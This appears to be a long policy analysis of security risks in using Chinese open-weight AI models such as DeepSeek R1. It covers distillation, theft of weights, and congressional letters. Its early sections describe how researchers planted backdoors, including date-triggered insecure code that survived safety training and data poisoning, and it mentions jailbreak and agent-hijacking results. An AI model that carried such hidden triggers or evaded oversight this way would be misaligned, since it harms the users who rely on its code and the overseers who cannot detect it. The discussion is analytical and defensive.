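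The word "injects" in VentureBeat's headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, suggests a deliberate act. The triggers added eight flaws per hundred answers to a baseline of 19, and a saboteur would probably want something more dependable. But the flaws are equally dangerous to a human rights group that asks R1 to build its website, whether or not anyone intended them.

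### How someone could plant a backdoor

Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a major published model, from China or anywhere else. But researchers have planted backdoors in their own models, and the method is simple.

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described several such models in the paper *Sleeper Agents*. They trained one on many programming requests paired with example answers. If the request stated that the year was 2023, the answer contained secure code, but if it stated 2024, the code had a flaw an attacker could exploit. Training adjusted the weights until the model reproduced both habits. Anyone who tested the finished model with "2023" in the prompt would have seen a normal programming assistant.

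The team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They showed the models examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour so they could train against it. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models. Training against the bad behaviour sometimes made things worse, because a model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely and behaved well when the trigger was absent. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so the paper is evidence that backdoors can last, but not that developers are using them.

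Someone other than the developer can plant a backdoor in a model by slipping documents into its training data. In October 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models did not require more documents, even though they trained on far more text.

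That backdoor only made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Planting a harmful behavior, such as writing exploitable code, might be much harder, and the team did not test any models close to R1's size. But any developer that trains on text from the internet is exposed to this kind of attack, so an American model could have a backdoor its developer doesn't know about.

### Can a user find one?

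Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor because the trigger could be any date, name or odd string of characters, and a tester could try a million prompts without using it.

People who have the weights can also examine the calculations inside the model. In April 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that a simple statistical test on a sleeper agent's internal activity could detect almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave. They cautioned that this might work less well on backdoors that arose in other ways. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so the scanner extracts fragments of these examples, reconstructs possible triggers from them and tests whether the triggers work. The largest model Microsoft tested it on had 14 billion parameters,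 and R1 is almost 50 times as large.

A clean scan would be reassuring, but it could not prove that a model has no backdoor. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of machine-learning model, a skilled attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test will detect, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. Nobody has shown that this happens in large language models.

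Organisations can still judge how likely a backdoor is. Thousands of people have run, altered and studied R1 since January 2025, and none has reported one. A developer that planted a backdoor would also leave evidence in every copy, where someone might discover the trigger years later. An operator could sabotage a single customer with much less risk through a hosted service, by sending that customer one bad answer. For most organisations, a deliberate backdoor in R1 is therefore a smaller worry than hijacking, which CAISI achieved repeatedly with ordinary attacks. A defence ministry, which a foreign state might go to great trouble to sabotage, could reasonably weigh the two risks differently.

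### What the holder of the weights can do

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it rather than rely on general benchmarks. For example, a charity that works with Tibetan refugees could give R1 the same programming task with and without the charity's name in the prompt, and compare the results. It should repeat each version many times, since a difference of a few percentage points doesn't show up in two or three answers. It should also test in every language its staff use. Whatever the tests show, someone has to review the code before using it, because 19% of R1's code was vulnerable even on neutral prompts.

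Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity's experts identified about 300 such subjects, and the company trained the model on about 40,000 prompts in several languages. In Perplexity's example, the original R1 answered a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price with Beijing's position on Taiwan, while the new version discussed the share price. Perplexity reported that the model was as good at mathematics and reasoning as before.

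Microsoft released its own version, MAI-DS-R1, two months later. Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 examples on subjects where people had reported bias, and 110,000 examples meant to make the model safer. Microsoft reported that the model answered more than 99% of prompts on previously blocked subjects, about as many as R1 1776, and that it produced less harmful content than R1 1776 or the original.

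These versions show that users can correct political refusals without DeepSeek's help, but the correction can be fragile. In 2025, Can Rager, Chris Wendler and colleagues found that the smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 discussed censored subjects freely at full precision, but that some of the refusals came back when they compressed the weights. Many people run compressed models to save memory, so they should test the compressed file rather than assume that the original's results apply.

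Neither company reported testing whether its version was harder to hijack, or whether it still wrote worse code for Uyghur customers. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, training that removes the political bias might also improve the code, but someone would have to test that. If R1 had a backdoor, either version could still have it, given how well the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived further training.

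Retraining can also increase censorship. Ticong mentions DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei made with Zhejiang University to block harmful requests and resist jailbreaks. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the blocked material included politically sensitive subjects. A user who picks a derivative for the "safe" in its name should check what its maker meant by the word.

The most useful protection for an agent is to limit what it can do. If an agent that sorts incoming email can't open the mailbox that receives login codes, a hijacker can't use it to steal them. The office can require a person to approve every message to a new address. It can also run any code the model writes on a machine that holds no passwords, and add filters such as the separate guard models that Hartford recommends. Limits on access work whether the model misbehaves because of a hijacker, a hidden trigger or an ordinary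 mistake, and they are just as worthwhile for an American model.

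## Which risks belong to the developer as an organisation?

Some objections to using R1 are about DeepSeek itself, so they apply however an office runs the model. Managers might object to the company's owners, its dealings with the Chinese army or the way it got its training data. They might also doubt that it will keep publishing models on the same terms. An office could run R1 on its own server, retrain it to remove its political bias and disconnect the server from the internet, and its managers might still have these objections, though some matter much less once the office has the weights.

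### Owners, subsidies and military ties

The leading Chinese developers have different kinds of owners. A hedge fund pays for DeepSeek. Luong notes that Z.ai began as a spinoff of Tsinghua University, and that MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong. Alibaba is a listed company and owns part of Moonshot.

Chinese developers receive some public support indirectly. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered cloud companies up to 50% off their electricity bills, and that Beijing subsidises customers who pay for access to models. These subsidies are poor evidence that officials decide what goes into a model, since American developers take public money too. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. However, a government that pays a developer gains some influence over it, beyond what it can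 legally demand.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Z.ai to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. The department said the company had helped to modernise China's military, and Z.ai replied that the decision had no factual basis. The case against DeepSeek is weaker because it rests on a request rather than a finding. In December 2025 two House committee chairmen and other Republicans asked the Pentagon to list DeepSeek and 16 other firms as Chinese military companies, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

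The unnamed American official whom Reuters quoted in June 2025 also alleged that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese army and its suppliers, and that it had provided services to military research institutes. The procurement records are weak evidence about the company, because an army can download R1 like anyone else, and using a model doesn't show that its developer works for the army. Chinese researchers with army links had already built a military tool on Meta's Llama, and Meta said it had not authorised this. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in 2026 and found that military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

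Services are different because DeepSeek's staff would have to provide them. If DeepSeek has provided services to a military, as alleged, a customer who refuses to deal with military suppliers has the same reason to avoid both the app and the downloaded file.

### How one company's service becomes another's weights

The main accusation against Chinese developers is that they trained their models on the answers of American ones. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that American developers also face lawsuits over training data, brought by artists, authors and media organisations, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

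A developer might distil a rival's model by sending 100,000 programming problems to the rival's API, keeping the answers that work and training its own model on them. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make the next token of each saved answer more likely. The developer can also use the rival's model to grade its own model's answers or generate new training problems. The developer never sees the rival's weights and gains only some of the rival model's abilities, but it can publish its own weights, which now contain those abilities.

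This can take little material. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

A model trained on a rival's outputs does not inherit the rival's filters, and it learns to refuse harmful requests only if its developer includes refusals in the training examples or adds them later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicit copies of its models are unlikely to keep their safeguards. This is plausible, but the company gives no test results. If the developer then publishes the new model's weights, people can download abilities that Anthropic had offered only through a monitored service,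 and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, whereas DeepSeek expressly allows people to distil R1. So an American company has permission to train on R1's answers, but a Chinese company that trains a competitor on Claude's answers is breaking Anthropic's terms, even if both use the same training program.

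### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

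Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, payment methods, timing and other records attached to the requests, and it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Its post does not include the records, so readers have to trust a company that sells competing models and campaigns for export controls. If the account is accurate, DeepSeek's researchers revealed a good deal about themselves to the American operator of a hosted service, as users of DeepSeek's app do to its Chinese operator.

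Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took up the issue in a White House memorandum on 23 April. He blamed foreign entities "principally based in China", according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026), and promised to help American companies identify such campaigns. He named no company, as Defense One (2026) noted, and cited information the government said it had. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also doubted whether the abilities of distilled models would last as American companies got better at detection. A developer that relies on distillation needs continued access to another company's service.

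In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to WDEZ's *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could hardly have built a model of 2.8 trillion parameters in that time, but it could have used Fable's answers late in training. Anthropic says MiniMax had earlier redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

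The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the fullest accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, and listed the American models each had used. They also described resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from, and prompts that get a model to write out reasoning its developer meant to conceal.

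The agencies tied DeepSeek's campaign to V3 and R1, but four of the models they said it used (Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4) came out after DeepSeek had released both, so they could only have contributed to later versions such as V3.1. Only the older models on the list, such as the GPT-4 variants, were available in time for the originals. The agencies also called V3's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report had already explained that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments.

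The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state had directed or coordinated the campaigns. The advisory is therefore much better evidence about the six companies than about the Chinese government.

None of the six firms responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek had addressed the question a year earlier, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company wrote that it had not deliberately included synthetic data in the last phase of training R1's base model, but that some of the web pages it had collected contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

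The Chinese government has replied several times. In July its commerce ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). The second claim has some support. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the American startup Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate training data. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, so its use by Thinking Machines does not answer the charge about fake accounts.

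In its September statement, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry went further. It objected to the American companies' terms themselves, including their broad geographic restrictions, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acts against Chinese developers. Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible in private. An American official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

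Washington and people close to the Chinese companies also disagree about how much distillation contributed to Chinese models' progress. The same official called it the main reason those models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers' work told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Judging by the amounts of data involved, both could be partly right. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than a tenth of 1% of that. But later training, in which a model learns to reason and use tools, needs far less text. DeepSeek made its six small R1 models with about 800,000 examples, so the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted could have made a real difference at that stage.

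The American response may affect ordinary customers too. The agencies advised developers to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. A law firm that sends thousands of similar requests could be mistaken for a distiller and would have trouble finding out that its answers had got worse. A company that runs its own copy of a model does not face this risk.

### Does using published weights help the developer?

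In letters to two American companies in April, the House chairmen argued that firms adopting Chinese open-weight models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". They also warned that the economy could come to depend on such models. Use of the weights might help the developer by bringing it money, data, reputation or future business, and it is useful to assess each of these separately.

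| How a customer uses the model | Payment to the developer | Users' data | Other gains for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own API | Full price | Every prompt | A customer it can cut off |
| R1 from a third-party host | None required | None unless the host sends it | Reputation |
| Kimi K3 from a large third-party host | Depends on the host's agreement with Moonshot | Depends on the host and its agreement | Reputation, and bargaining power over the host |
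| R1 on the customer's own server | None | None | Little, unless the customer publishes improvements or wants the next version |

People who use R1 fund DeepSeek only if they use its own service or one that buys from it. The MIT licence requires no payment and no report of who uses the model. DeepSeek does gain in reputation when people download its models, and it can learn from improvements that users publish. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to further development, which leads to more adoption. A company that keeps its changes to itself contributes very little to this loop.

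Newer licences have made payment more likely. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, only the largest commercial users had to display the model's name. Willison (2026) found that the K3 licence also requires a "Model as a Service" business to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the business and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over any 12 months. The limit applies to all their revenue, not just revenue from K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* estimates that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

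Read literally, the clause covers more than resale. A retailer in the same group as a large cloud company would need an agreement to use K3 for any commercial purpose, even on its own machines. The clause would not require an agreement from a hospital with no such affiliate, however large the hospital's revenue.

By the evening of 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, seven companies were offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. Willison noted that most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the clinic with 1,000 notes a day would pay about $180 a month if each note had 1,000 tokens and each summary 200, ignoring any tokens the model used for reasoning. If the clinic used Moonshot's API, all of that would go to Moonshot. If it rented K3 from an American host, Moonshot might get a share, and the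 clinic would have to ask the host whether it did.

Unlike DeepSeek with R1, Moonshot can also use its required agreement to ask hosts for data. It could make access to prompts a condition of the agreement, as Anthropic did for a time with Amazon. There is no public sign that Moonshot has done so, but a customer can no longer rule it out just because the weights are available to download.

MiniMax goes further still with its licence for M2.7, which allows free use only for non-commercial purposes (ScanCode LicenseDB, *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, 2026). A business that wanted to summarise contracts on its own server would first need written authorisation, so MiniMax would learn who its commercial users were. MiniMax could sue a company that ignored the licence, but it could not switch off that company's copy.

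Dependence is the strongest part of the chairmen's argument, although one of their figures overstates it. They wrote that the Chinese share of global AI workloads had reportedly risen from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Those numbers closely match a study of only one marketplace, OpenRouter, where open Chinese models reached nearly 30% of traffic in some weeks but averaged about 13% over the year.

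The harder it is for a business to switch models, the more it depends on the developer. The office that summarises contracts could replace R1 with another model after a few days of testing. A company that has spent millions of dollars retraining a Chinese model, as Cursor may have, would have to repeat much of that work on a different base. The Chinese commerce ministry said in its July statement that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. The ministry cites this as opposition to sanctions, but it is also evidence that some firms would find it hard to do without these models.

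Developers can change the licence for new versions but cannot withdraw the permission they gave for old ones. A company that builds on R1 can keep using it under the MIT licence, but should check a successor's licence before switching. The American government worries about a similar dependence on its own suppliers. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that requires vendors to get government approval before disabling, degrading or changing AI systems the military relies on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

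### When somebody steals the weights

The same memorandum directs agencies to protect leading American models from theft. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the complete model, whereas a distiller gets only an imitation of some of its abilities. The thief can run the model without the developer's filters, remove its refusals and publish it. A security failure at the developer can therefore turn a model offered only as a hosted service into a file that nobody controls. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, a thief who took Fable's weights could have gained abilities that Anthropic offered only to selected partners.

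Unauthorised use of a service is less serious than theft of the weights, because an operator can shut intruders out of a service but can't stop them from using weights they already have. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating claims that outsiders had gained access to an earlier version of Mythos.

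Weights can leak through a developer's staff and customers as well as through hackers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model, copies of which spread online. American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI secrets. The engineer had taken files about chips and data centres, not weights, but an insider with different access could take both.

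One defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the developer's network. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, which a thief could copy in about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take two weeks, giving the developer far more time to notice. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter security that included such limits and required two people to approve access to weights. It designed these measures mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not promise that they would stop the most capable governments. A year earlier, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND had concluded that defending against those governments would take years of work and government help.

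Z.ai and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to invest in protecting unreleased weights. DeepSeek was not among them. A few months later, Wiz found an open DeepSeek database, which is a bad sign for the company's security in general, though the database contained logs and not weights. Stealing R1 would be pointless now that its weights are public, but a developer that publishes its models still has reasons to guard them before release. While Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3 for safety reasons, a thief could have ended the delay by leaking the weights. An intruder who altered a model just before its release could also plant a backdoor in every official copy, and users would not detect it by comparing their copy's fingerprint with the official one.

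Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to securing the weights of their riskiest models until they publish or delete them. The code exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download. So each time a developer publishes a stronger model, the code requires less protection for the weaker models that other companies keep closed.

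## Where have testimony and policy papers run the three together?

Many of the warnings about Chinese AI that reached Washington in 2025 and 2026 made a sound claim about the developer, the weights or the hosted service, but often then applied it to one of the other two. By November 2026, two House committees had separated the three on the important question of whether data reaches China, but not on several others.

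### OpenAI's proposals to the White House

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. In them Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president of global affairs, called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and concluded that its users give up their privacy and security. Lehane's reasons were that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to comply with demands for user data, and that DeepSeek uses the data to train more capable systems for the Chinese Communist Party's use.

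"State-subsidized" and "state-controlled" describe the developer. Lehane cited no evidence for either, and Meinhardt and colleagues later concluded that DeepSeek achieved its early success with little or no direct state support. "Freely available" could mean that the app is free to use or that anyone may download the weights. The maker of a free app may well want its users' data, but someone who downloads the weights gives DeepSeek no data. The privacy claim is therefore true of DeepSeek's own app, website and API, but false of R1 on Bedrock, where Amazon had begun offering it three days earlier. Even for the app, the public evidence supports only part of the claim, because DeepSeek's policies let it train on prompts but nothing in them suggests that it does so for the party.

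Lehane also saw "significant risk in building on top of DeepSeek models in critical infrastructure", because the party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. A power company that used DeepSeek's API would face this risk immediately. If the company had instead downloaded R1 in January, an order from Beijing in March could not have changed its copy. But companies that build on a model usually want the next version too, so the warning is reasonable if it refers to weights DeepSeek had not yet published. The warning would also apply to R1 if Beijing had ordered a backdoor before the release, though nobody has found one.

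A third claim was that DeepSeek's models more willingly explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud. This willingness comes from the weights, so it applies wherever the model runs, unless the host adds filters. Lehane linked to a test in which the network company Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 with an automated jailbreak, and all 50 worked. Lehane thought the model's willingness reflected the party's attitude to American intellectual property. In Cisco's comparison, however, the same kind of attack succeeded 96% of the time on the largest Llama 3.1 model and 86% of the time on OpenAI's own GPT-4o. Weak refusals were common at the time, so R1's didn't need a political explanation.

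The submission became best known for proposing a ban on "PRC-produced equipment (e.g., Huawei Ascend chips) and models that violate user privacy" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). The ban is one of several possible security requirements listed for data centres in "Tier I" countries, the American allies and other trusted states that would get the easiest access to American chips. It could cover every Chinese model, on the assumption that they all violate privacy, or only the ones that do. On the narrower reading, an allied data centre could probably still run R1's weights.

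TechCrunch reported the same day that OpenAI had called for bans on Chinese models, and several other outlets followed. Its reporter pointed out that OpenAI might have meant DeepSeek's API, its downloadable models or both, and that the downloadable models had no mechanism for passing user data to the Chinese government. OpenAI then told TechCrunch that it did not want to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek's, and that it wanted more countries to get American computing power on condition that their data centres did not rely on risky Chinese technology. This explanation fits where the ban appears in the submission, but a reader who had just seen Lehane warn about DeepSeek users' privacy and security could easily have expected a wider ban.

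In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the export rule that had created the tiers, so the proposed condition no longer had a rule to attach to.

Anthropic had sent its submission a week before OpenAI's, and its complaint about DeepSeek was narrower. It reported that R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons, even when they were clearly malicious. This claim is about the weights, so it applies equally to a copy that an office runs itself. Anthropic used it to argue that the government should be able to test powerful models quickly, whether foreign or American. Testing suits this problem because it can reveal what a model will answer, which a rule about where data goes cannot do. However, Anthropic did not publish the questions, and like OpenAI it competes with DeepSeek.

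### Chatbots and agents

Much of the political argument about DeepSeek that spring concerned user data reaching China. On 8 April, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation that works on innovation policy, testified at a House science subcommittee hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (Fist, 2025) focused on how the models might behave.

Fist gave separate figures for the app and the weights. People used DeepSeek's chatbot app more than 800 million times in March, compared with 5 billion uses of ChatGPT (the page cited in the footnote covers February). They had downloaded DeepSeek's models more than 12 million times, compared with 24 million downloads for Meta's. By these counts, the app had about a sixth of the leading chatbot's use, but the weights had about half as many downloads as the leading American open models. A policy aimed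 only at the app would have missed the model downloads, where DeepSeek was closer to its American rival.

Fist worried that models could contain undetectable backdoors or spread an ideology. Fist thought these risks were "likely not an acute threat to national security" as long as people used Chinese models only in chatbots. But if American or allied organisations deployed agents based on DeepSeek's models, this would be "a clear vector for national security risks". Fist cited *Sleeper Agents* and suggested that a model could behave normally until a certain date, or until it detected that it was running in an American organisation's network.

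This distinction is useful because it depends on what a model can do rather than who developed it. An agent with a backdoor could cause damage whether it used DeepSeek's API or a copy on the organisation's own server, while a chatbot would need a person to act on what it wrote. But Fist's reassurance about chatbots covers only backdoors and propaganda. If an engineer at a defence company pasted a design into DeepSeek's app, the design would go to Hangzhou even if the model had no backdoor. The reassurance holds for a chatbot whose weights run on a trusted host, but a reader could wrongly extend it to the app.

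Fist ran the three together once, when explaining why backdoors were a greater concern in Chinese models, by arguing that the party can exert "top-down control of companies and their products". The party has that control over a product that the company still operates or has not yet released. Once an American organisation has downloaded the weights, the party's influence over them is limited to what the developer had already put in them.

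CAISI's tests that September supported Fist's emphasis on agents, but they showed that outsiders could hijack agents, not that Beijing could trigger hidden behavior in them.

Fist also asked for a government team, possibly at NIST, that could assess foreign models before they made headlines. OpenAI had similarly proposed testing foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave this work to NIST's AI Safety Institute, which it renamed CAISI. The White House repeated the assignment in its July AI plan and also told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

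### The China committee's report on DeepSeek

Eight days after the science hearing, the House's select committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee wrote in its summary that the app "siphons data back" to China, makes its users less secure and relies on a model that covertly censors and manipulates information. It added that DeepSeek appeared to have built the model with stolen American technology and restricted American chips, and it called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security. These accusations do not all concern the same thing, and each needs its own evidence.

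DeepSeek's privacy policy confirms that the accusation about data is true of its app and website. The committee also said that DeepSeek funnelled Americans' data through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the US government lists as a Chinese military company. The security firm Feroot had found code on DeepSeek's login page that could send information to China Mobile. The Associated Press, which reported the finding in February, added that researchers who tested logins from North America had seen no data go there but could not rule it out for other users. The evidence therefore showed a possible route to China Mobile, which is less than the committee claimed. None of this evidence concerned people who ran the weights on other computers.

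The committee also wrote that DeepSeek altered or suppressed more than 85% of its answers on subjects such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights. Censorship can come from the weights or from the service. In January 2025 journalists watched the app begin to answer a sensitive question, then delete the text and offer to talk about something else. A filter on DeepSeek's computers deleted the text, and a copy of R1 on an office server does not have that filter. The copy does have the refusals and stock phrases that DeepSeek trained into the model. A test of the app therefore cannot show how much censorship remains in a downloaded copy.

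The 85% figure is also hard to compare with CAISI's later finding that 5% of V3.1's English answers agreed with party narratives. A refusal counts as suppression in the first measure but not as agreement in the second.

The accusations about distillation and chips concern the developer. If true, they may be good reasons to investigate DeepSeek or its suppliers, but they don't make its app less private or its weights less secure.

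The committee exists to investigate China, so it could reasonably put everything it knew about one company into one report. The report's recommendations were also narrower than its summary, since they dealt at length with export controls, which affect what a developer can train. The committee wrote to the chipmaker Nvidia on the same day to ask about sales in Asia. In June, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies.

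### Why Microsoft banned an app and sold the model

On 8 May 2025 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Senate Commerce Committee that Microsoft did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app. Smith was concerned that their data would go to China and that Chinese propaganda would influence the answers. For the same reasons, Microsoft had not put the app in its app store. But Microsoft had been offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers of its Azure cloud since 29 January, nine days after the model came out.

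The two decisions are consistent on data, since Azure customers' prompts go to Microsoft, not DeepSeek. Smith's concern about propaganda is harder to reconcile with selling the model, because R1's political training is in the weights, so Azure customers get it too.

Smith answered that Microsoft had been able to go into the model and change its "code" to remove harmful effects. The weights contain no code to edit. Smith was probably simplifying a description of retraining, since Microsoft had released MAI-DS-R1, its retrained version, three weeks earlier. But a senator could have understood that Microsoft had found and removed a mechanism for sending data to China, which the weights never had.

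Azure also continued to offer the original R1, so customers got the retrained version only if they chose it. TechCrunch noted in its coverage of the hearing that Microsoft had not explained exactly what it had changed. Still, Microsoft had treated the app and the weights differently in its own business, a distinction many of its critics did not make. It later added newer DeepSeek models to Azure.

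### The letters to Airbnb and Anysphere

In April 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They wrote to Airbnb, which used Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor and had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The committee said the investigation covered "low-cost, open-weight, and API-accessible systems". Grouping open-weight and API-accessible systems together obscured who runs the model, which is the most important question for customers' privacy.

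In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), Chairman Moolenaar said that Chinese AI companies "could turn over data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere" if their government asked. He assumed that the Chinese companies run the models themselves. Alibaba would have data to turn over if it ran Qwen for Airbnb, but not if Airbnb or an American host ran it. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* likewise described lawmakers' concerns as being about sharing "wide swaths of data" with AI companies in China.

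The letter to Airbnb supported its warning with testimony from a March hearing on Chinese AI and robotics. Witnesses said that technologies from "adversary-controlled technology ecosystems" could bring surveillance, exposure of sensitive data and "persistent access to critical infrastructure systems". A robot that reports to its manufacturer and takes updates from it could create all three risks. A downloaded model could help an intruder only if it ran as an agent with access to the relevant systems, and then the intruder could be anyone who hijacked it.

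The letter to Anysphere concentrated on distillation. The chairmen argued that Chinese developers copied the abilities of American models without their safeguards, and that the results could reach hostile states, terrorists and criminals. Their argument concerns the developer's conduct and the weights it publishes. Anysphere's part in this is less clear, because anyone could already download Kimi K2.5, so a terrorist gained nothing when Cursor built a programming tool on it. The chairmen could have argued that a well-known American customer improves Moonshot's reputation, which is true but a much smaller matter.

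The chairmen did not yet know how either company ran its models, and had written to find out, asking for documents and a briefing. Moolenaar's statement would have been correct if either company had been using a Chinese developer's API.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, replied in May that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba or any other Chinese company and gave them no data, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026). A longer version carried by ArcaMax also quotes him as saying, "An open-source model does not have access to data."

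Chesky was right that Alibaba has no access to guests' data, but he put the general point too strongly. A model that answers Airbnb's guests has to process what they write, and it may also have access to their bookings if Airbnb connects it to them. An attacker would not need Alibaba's help to get the assistant to reveal another guest's address, and Chesky's reply did not cover that possibility.

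### One letter, two versions

The chairmen's tone had changed by July, when they extended the investigation to the delivery company DoorDash. They acknowledged that American companies might choose Chinese open-weight models because these were capable, cheap and easy to customise, and offered an alternative to a few proprietary suppliers. They wanted "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". They said they were worried about growing dependence on developers under Chinese jurisdiction, which better describes the risk to a company that runs its own copy of a model.

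The two committees published different versions of the letter's most important sentence. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), from the House Committee on Homeland Security, says the federal government should "scrutinize" American companies' reliance on Chinese models and strengthen American alternatives. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, says it should "reduce" that reliance by strengthening the alternatives. Both pages carry the same date. The difference could be left over from an earlier draft, but it matters to a company like DoorDash. Under the first version, DoorDash might only have to explain its choice of model, while the goal of the second is for companies to use Chinese models less.

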